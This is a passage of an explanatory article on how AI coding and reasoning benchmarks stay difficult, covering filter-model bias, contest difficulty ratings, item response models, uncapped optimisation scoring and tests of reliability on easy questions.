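Another of their results is more consistent with a penalty. They published ten tasks from an eleventh company, a fictional law firm, which ranked as the easiest of the eleven under the same filter. The four models whose developers also made the filter models scored an average of 10.2 points higher on these tasks than on the main benchmark, compared with 3.1 points for the other five models. A filter that penalised those developers' models more on its hardest selections would produce this pattern. But ten tasks from one company are too few to rule out chance or a difference in the type of work.

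### Mixed panels and their limits

Using filter models from several developers limits the influence of any one developer. The final filter for LiveCodeBench-Plus had a 75% ceiling, so it rejected a problem as too easy only if more than 24 of 32 attempts succeeded. The six GPT and Gemini models made 24 of those attempts. Even if all 24 succeeded, the problem was rejected only if DeepSeek or Qwen also solved it at least once.

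Still, GPT and Gemini models had three quarters of the weight in every average. A benchmark builder could avoid this by averaging the models from each developer first, then averaging across developers. That would not correct for similarities between models from different developers, such as the one between the Google and Writer models.

Using a panel also doesn't make comparisons with models outside it fair. If the builder adds Model C to the panel and drops only the problems that A, B and C all solve, 35 problems remain and the three models tie at 43%. An equally good model outside the panel could still score higher, for the same reason that C outscored A and B. The benchmark also becomes easier for A and B, which scored 33% on the earlier version.

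Phang and colleagues suggest using several filter models to reduce the penalty on any one of them, but point out that this costs more and doesn't solve the problem of questions that people disagree on. They also recommend against using a filter model's score to judge how difficult the filtered set is.

Builders should at least disclose the exact versions of the filter models, their settings and the number of attempts, and mark those models on the leaderboard. Readers can then judge which models a bias is likely to favour. To estimate the size of the bias, they also need the results for every problem in the original pool, including those the builders dropped.

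### Testing for family bias

A builder can also test for bias directly, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did for *JMedEthicBench*, which measures whether models resist harmful medical requests in Japanese. Their filter kept a request if at least two of five models refused it. Bias would therefore raise the scores of models from the same families as those five, whereas bias from a solve-rate filter would lower them.

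Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model in both the filter and the evaluation. Its safety score was 9.06 out of 10, below the 9.36 of Claude Opus 4.1. This is weak evidence against bias, because Opus may simply be safer.

They then compared the five filter families with three outside models, which averaged 6.17. Claude and GPT models averaged about 8.8, Qwen 6.3, and Gemini and DeepSeek about 5.6. A strong bias shared by all five families should have raised them all above the outside models, but differences in safety between the families could hide such a bias.

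A statistical test found no significant difference between the 15 family models and the three outside ones (p = 0.30). With only three outside models, the test could easily miss a real bias. Another method gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 2.11 points for the difference, so the data are compatible with a large effect. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out some remaining bias.

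Several models wrote the benchmark's conversations. The researchers' most useful test checked whether a model family scored differently on conversations written by its own member. They subtracted each model's average score and each question's average score to remove differences in the models' overall safety and the questions' difficulty. Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on their own family's conversations, while Gemini and Qwen showed no significant difference. This test only measures the effect of who wrote a conversation, so the filter could still have introduced a bias.

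The same approach would work for a solve-rate filter on code. The builder makes two benchmarks from the same pool, one filtered with Model A and one with Model B, and compares each model's scores on the two. In the first example, Model C scores 50% on both. A2 scores 20% on the benchmark filtered with A and 45% on the one filtered with B, which shows that it is similar to A even though all the models scored the same on the full pool.

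The two benchmarks also allow a fairer comparison of A and B. If the builder scores each model only on the set filtered with the other, both score 50%, the same as C. Because A and B would be taking different tests, this works only if the two sets are similarly difficult.

Both methods need a large pool of candidate problems. With 20 problems in each set, A2's 25-point gap is only five problems, which could be chance. If models reliably solve most problems in the pool, a builder might need thousands of candidates to get two filtered sets large enough for a dependable test.

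## Other ways to keep a benchmark difficult

A builder who doesn't want to penalise any filter model can choose hard problems by looking at how people did on them, without running any models. Another option is to keep every problem and change the scoring method.

### Difficulty ratings from contests

Zheng and colleagues sort the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro into three tiers by Codeforces rating. Easy problems are rated up to 2000, and a world-class contestant can typically solve one in about 15 minutes with textbook techniques. Medium problems are rated above 2000 and up to 3000, and they combine two or more standard algorithms with harder mathematical reasoning. Hard problems are rated above 3000. More than 99.9% of participants fail to solve them, and sometimes nobody solves them during the contest.

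The first version had 584 problems from before 25 April 2025. The table gives the results for three of the 20 models that Zheng and colleagues tested.

| Tier | Problem rating | o4-mini-high | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Up to 2000 | 83.1% | 70.4% | 9.9% |
| Medium | Above 2000, up to 3000 | 53.5% | 25.4% | 0% |
| Hard | Above 3000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

None of the 20 models solved a hard problem. The easy and medium percentages are all multiples of 1/71, so they probably come from one attempt at each of 71 problems per tier. If so, o4-mini-high's medium score has a standard error of about 6 points.

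The highest rating in the first results on the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues was 2116, for o4-mini-high. In an entry from May 2026, Codesota, a site that collects published results, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2887. By the standard Elo formula, a contestant with that rating would solve about 99% of problems rated 2000 and 34% of those rated 3000. The easy tier is therefore probably close to saturated for the best models, and they can probably now solve some problems in the hard tier.

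A benchmark that is difficult for people can still saturate. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) covers problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for the world's best school-age programmers. By 19 November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra had both scored 100%.

Contest ratings have two advantages over a solve-rate filter. They don't depend on any model's weaknesses, so they don't put one developer's models at a disadvantage. When contestants have solved a problem, their accepted programs also prove that it can be solved, although a benchmark builder who writes new tests may introduce errors that make it unsolvable. The main drawback is that ratings require many people to attempt the same problem under the same rules, which seldom happens in everyday software work.

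### Where people and models disagree

Human difficulty ratings help only if models struggle with the same problems as people. In CL4SE, Hu and colleagues found that LeetCode's difficulty labels only loosely matched Qwen3-32B's results. Selecting only problems labeled "hard" would have excluded 535 of the 636 that the model solved least often and included 111 that it solved more often.

The first LiveCodeBench Pro results also fit human ratings poorly. By the Elo formula, a contestant with o4-mini-high's rating would solve about 19% of problems spread evenly across the medium tier, but the model solved 53.5%. Most of the tested problems may have been near the bottom of the tier. A problem's difficulty for humans may also affect the model's success less than it affects a person's, in which case the estimates for Gemini 3.1 Pro are rough too.

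The type of problem also affects difficulty. Zheng and colleagues calculated separate ratings for different topics and found that models' ratings varied more between topics than people's did. Models did well on problems that need a known data structure or a systematic derivation. Most models had ratings below 1500 on game theory and greedy problems, which often depend on spotting one short insight. Two problems with the same human rating can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

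Outside code, too, problems that are hard for people are not always hard for models. *The Shared Word* (2026) compares people and models on Dutch word puzzles. Models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgments got wrong, and the researchers who inspected those puzzles couldn't find a single cause.

### Reporting hard problems separately

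A builder can use models' results to label problems by difficulty without dropping any. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a multilingual set of 300 command-line tasks, pools 30 attempts by six models at each task. A task is easy if at least two thirds of the attempts succeed, hard if fewer than one third do, and medium otherwise. This gives 133 easy, 86 medium and 81 hard tasks. The labels describe difficulty for those six models, so they will go out of date, but relabelling the tasks takes much less work than building a new benchmark.

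*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, keeps all 642 tasks and reports results on a hard group of 51 separately. Frontier models solve about 99% of the full set. OpenAI's Astra and Google's Gemini tied on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solved 46 of the hard ones and Gemini solved 30. That 16-task difference is 2.5 percentage points on the full benchmark and 31 on the hard group.

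The wider gap adds no new evidence, and because the builders chose the group partly from models' failures, it may exaggerate some models' weaknesses. Readers can allow for this because the full results are also reported. Some of Gemini's failures may also reflect speed, as 13 of its runs failed after reaching the 50-minute limit. Even the hard group didn't separate the top four systems, so ranking them will require harder tasks.

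### Estimating ability and difficulty together

An item response model uses all the problems at once. It gives the chance that a model solves a problem as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the problem's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The Elo formula has the same shape, with one fixed value of a for every problem.

Nobody knows these values in advance, so a computer starts with guesses and adjusts them until the predicted chances fit the recorded successes and failures as well as possible. A problem's estimated difficulty rises if strong models fail it, and a model's estimated ability rises if it solves problems with high estimated difficulty. Only the differences between abilities and difficulties affect the predictions, so the researcher can put zero anywhere on the scale.

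If two problems both have a discrimination of 1, a model with an ability of 4 has a 98% chance of solving the one with difficulty 0 and a 73% chance of solving the one with difficulty 3. Success on the easy problem was almost certain, so it barely changes the estimate of the model's ability. The builder can therefore keep the easy problem without obscuring the information from the hard one.

This doesn't necessarily change the ranking. If every model attempts every problem once and all the problems have the same discrimination, a model's estimated ability depends only on how many problems it solves, so the ranking is the same as by pass@1. If discrimination varies, solving problems with higher discrimination counts for more.

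The benefit is larger when models attempt different problems. A builder can add harder problems, stop running new models on the easiest ones, and still place old and new models on one scale if enough results overlap. Sun and colleagues, for example, have fitted statistical models of this kind to individual problems in 25 benchmarks.

An item response model doesn't help once a benchmark is saturated. If a model solves every problem, the fit keeps improving as its estimated ability rises, so the data put no upper limit on that estimate. The method also needs results from enough models to estimate a difficulty and a discrimination for every problem. It doesn't correct for contamination either, because memorised solutions raise a model's estimated ability in the same way as real skill.

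### One scale for many benchmarks

The same idea works for whole benchmarks, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, showed. They replaced the chance of solving one problem with a model's score on a benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the previous formula, C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α reflects how much the tasks vary in difficulty. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

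In a made-up case with both slopes set to 1, a model scores 88% on an old benchmark and 12% on a new one. By the formula, the model is 2 units above the old benchmark's difficulty and 2 below the new one's, so the benchmarks are 4 units apart. An earlier model that scored 50% on the old benchmark is then 4 units behind a later model that scores 50% on the new one, even though the two have no benchmark in common. A builder who replaces an easy benchmark with a harder one can use this method to keep the historical record, as long as some models have scores on both.

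Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, fewer than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They warn that it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Most models still score close to zero on those, and such scores barely indicate how far a model is from succeeding.

A single number for capability also hides specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than the formula predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. Epoch AI now uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, where the same limitation affects the leading models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra has the highest overall score, with 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering alone, so the overall ranking would mislead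 someone choosing a coding model.

### Scores without a ceiling

Pass/fail scoring can't distinguish between programs that all pass. Open-ended optimisation problems have no known best answer, so a better program can still score higher than a good one.

*FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) contains 156 such problems, 107 adapted from programming contests and 49 from computer science research. One is to write a program that packs irregular block shapes into the smallest possible rectangle. The grader checks that no blocks overlap and then measures how much of the rectangle they fill. A human expert's program filled 87%, and GPT-5's filled 47%. Both answers are valid, so a grader that checked only validity would have scored them the same.

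Most of the scores do have a ceiling, however. A typical rule compares a program's result v with that of a simple baseline and that of an expert's reference program:

score = 100 × (v − v_baseline) / (v_reference − v_baseline)

A program that does worse than the baseline gets 0 and one that does better than the expert's reference solution gets 100, so beating the expert usually earns nothing extra. For some problems, Mang and colleagues do give extra points for beating the reference. In square packing, the reference earns 95 points and a better solution can earn up to five more.

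When models approach the reference, the builders can replace it with a better one. GPT-5 scored 74 on a problem about filling a bag with treasure. If a new reference program increased the expert's lead over the baseline by 20%, the same GPT-5 program would score about 62. This makes the test harder without changing the problem, but the builders have to recalculate old scores to keep them comparable.

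In December 2025, the best model on the contest-style problems, Gemini 3.0 Pro, averaged 29 points, compared with 95 for human experts. It beat the simple baseline on 65% of problems, so it would have scored 65% if beating the baseline had counted as a pass. The graded score therefore left much more room for improvement. But part of the gap with experts comes from how the problems were chosen, because Mang and colleagues accepted a contest-style problem only if the human reference was significantly better than the best model's program. This also filters problems by model performance, and it could put the models they used for the comparison at a disadvantage.

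Later systems may have closed much of the gap. *Algorithm Engineering on Frontier-CS*, a page on the results-tracking site Wizwand, lists a median score of 75.5 for a method called EvoX in February 2026. The scores are not directly comparable, because EvoX had 100 rounds to improve its answers, while Gemini 3.0 Pro's 29 points came from single attempts.

*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie et al., 2025) uses 40 AtCoder contests in which people spend between four hours and two weeks improving one program. In one contest, the program plans a delivery route, and a shorter route always scores better. To combine results from such different problems, the benchmark converts each one into a "performance" figure based on where it would have ranked among the human contestants. This brings back a ceiling, because no program can rank above first place. Evaluators could still use the original contest scores to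 compare programs that beat every human.

o3-high averaged 1044 on this scale when it gave a single answer and any errors were then fixed, compared with an average of 1260 for people. When o4-mini-high had four hours to improve each program, its average rose from 841 to 1520, which would put it in the top 22% of people. Imajuku and colleagues found no notable change in performance at the models' training cutoffs, so contamination probably had little effect.

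The format is expensive. The four-hour runs cost about $7 a problem for o4-mini-high, and a more elaborate system that wrote about 1,000 programs per problem cost about $100 a problem. The benchmark is also small, with only 40 problems. Imajuku and colleagues argue that long contests reduce the effect of luck within each problem. That reduces the variation between attempts, but not the uncertainty from having so few problems.

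Open-ended tests can still challenge current models. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gives each model an hour to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft. GPT-6 Astra came first, but its programs won only 7% of games against the three strongest programs written by people. If models start winning nearly every game, the builder can add stronger opponents. Some models scored close together, with the third, fourth and fifth all between 37 and 39.

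These benchmarks measure a different skill from ordinary code tests, so a high score on one doesn't guarantee a high score on the other. Experiments and clever shortcuts help in finding a shorter route, whereas much everyday programming has to meet a fixed specification.

### What easy problems can measure

A benchmark of hard problems can't measure how reliably a model does easy work. A filter with a 75% solve-rate ceiling drops a problem whether models solve it 80% or 99.9% of the time. A company that runs 1,000 such tasks a day would have 200 failures at the first rate and one at the second.

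*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests this kind of reliability with 544 questions that most people can answer. They are general questions, not programming problems. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The questions form 136 groups of four. Each group has an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

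The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and all the variations in a group, their average fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%.

An average score doesn't show this kind of inconsistency. Suppose one model always solves 97 of 100 problems and never solves the other three, while another has a 97% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 97%. If a problem counts only when all of four attempts succeed, the first model still scores 97%, but the second scores 89% (0.97⁴).

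Requiring consistency also separated models that otherwise looked the same. Among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the share of groups with at least one success ranged only from 98.5% to 100%, while the share answered consistently ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Part of this spread is arithmetic, since requiring four successes in a row turns scores of 98% and 96% into about 92% and 85%. But repeated attempts also give new information about reliability, which dropping easy problems does not.

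*Humanity's First Exam* is a filtered benchmark. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed at least one of its four attempts. This filter is very mild. A question that each model solved 98% of the time would still have about a one in three chance of being kept. The builders also looked for questions on which a failure would seem absurd, so models probably do better on easy questions in general than on these. The failure rates are also a poor guide to performance on code, because 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

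A code benchmark could apply the same method to the easy problems that a filter would normally drop. The main drawback is that rare failures take many attempts to find. Even if a model succeeds in all of 300 independent attempts, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1%.
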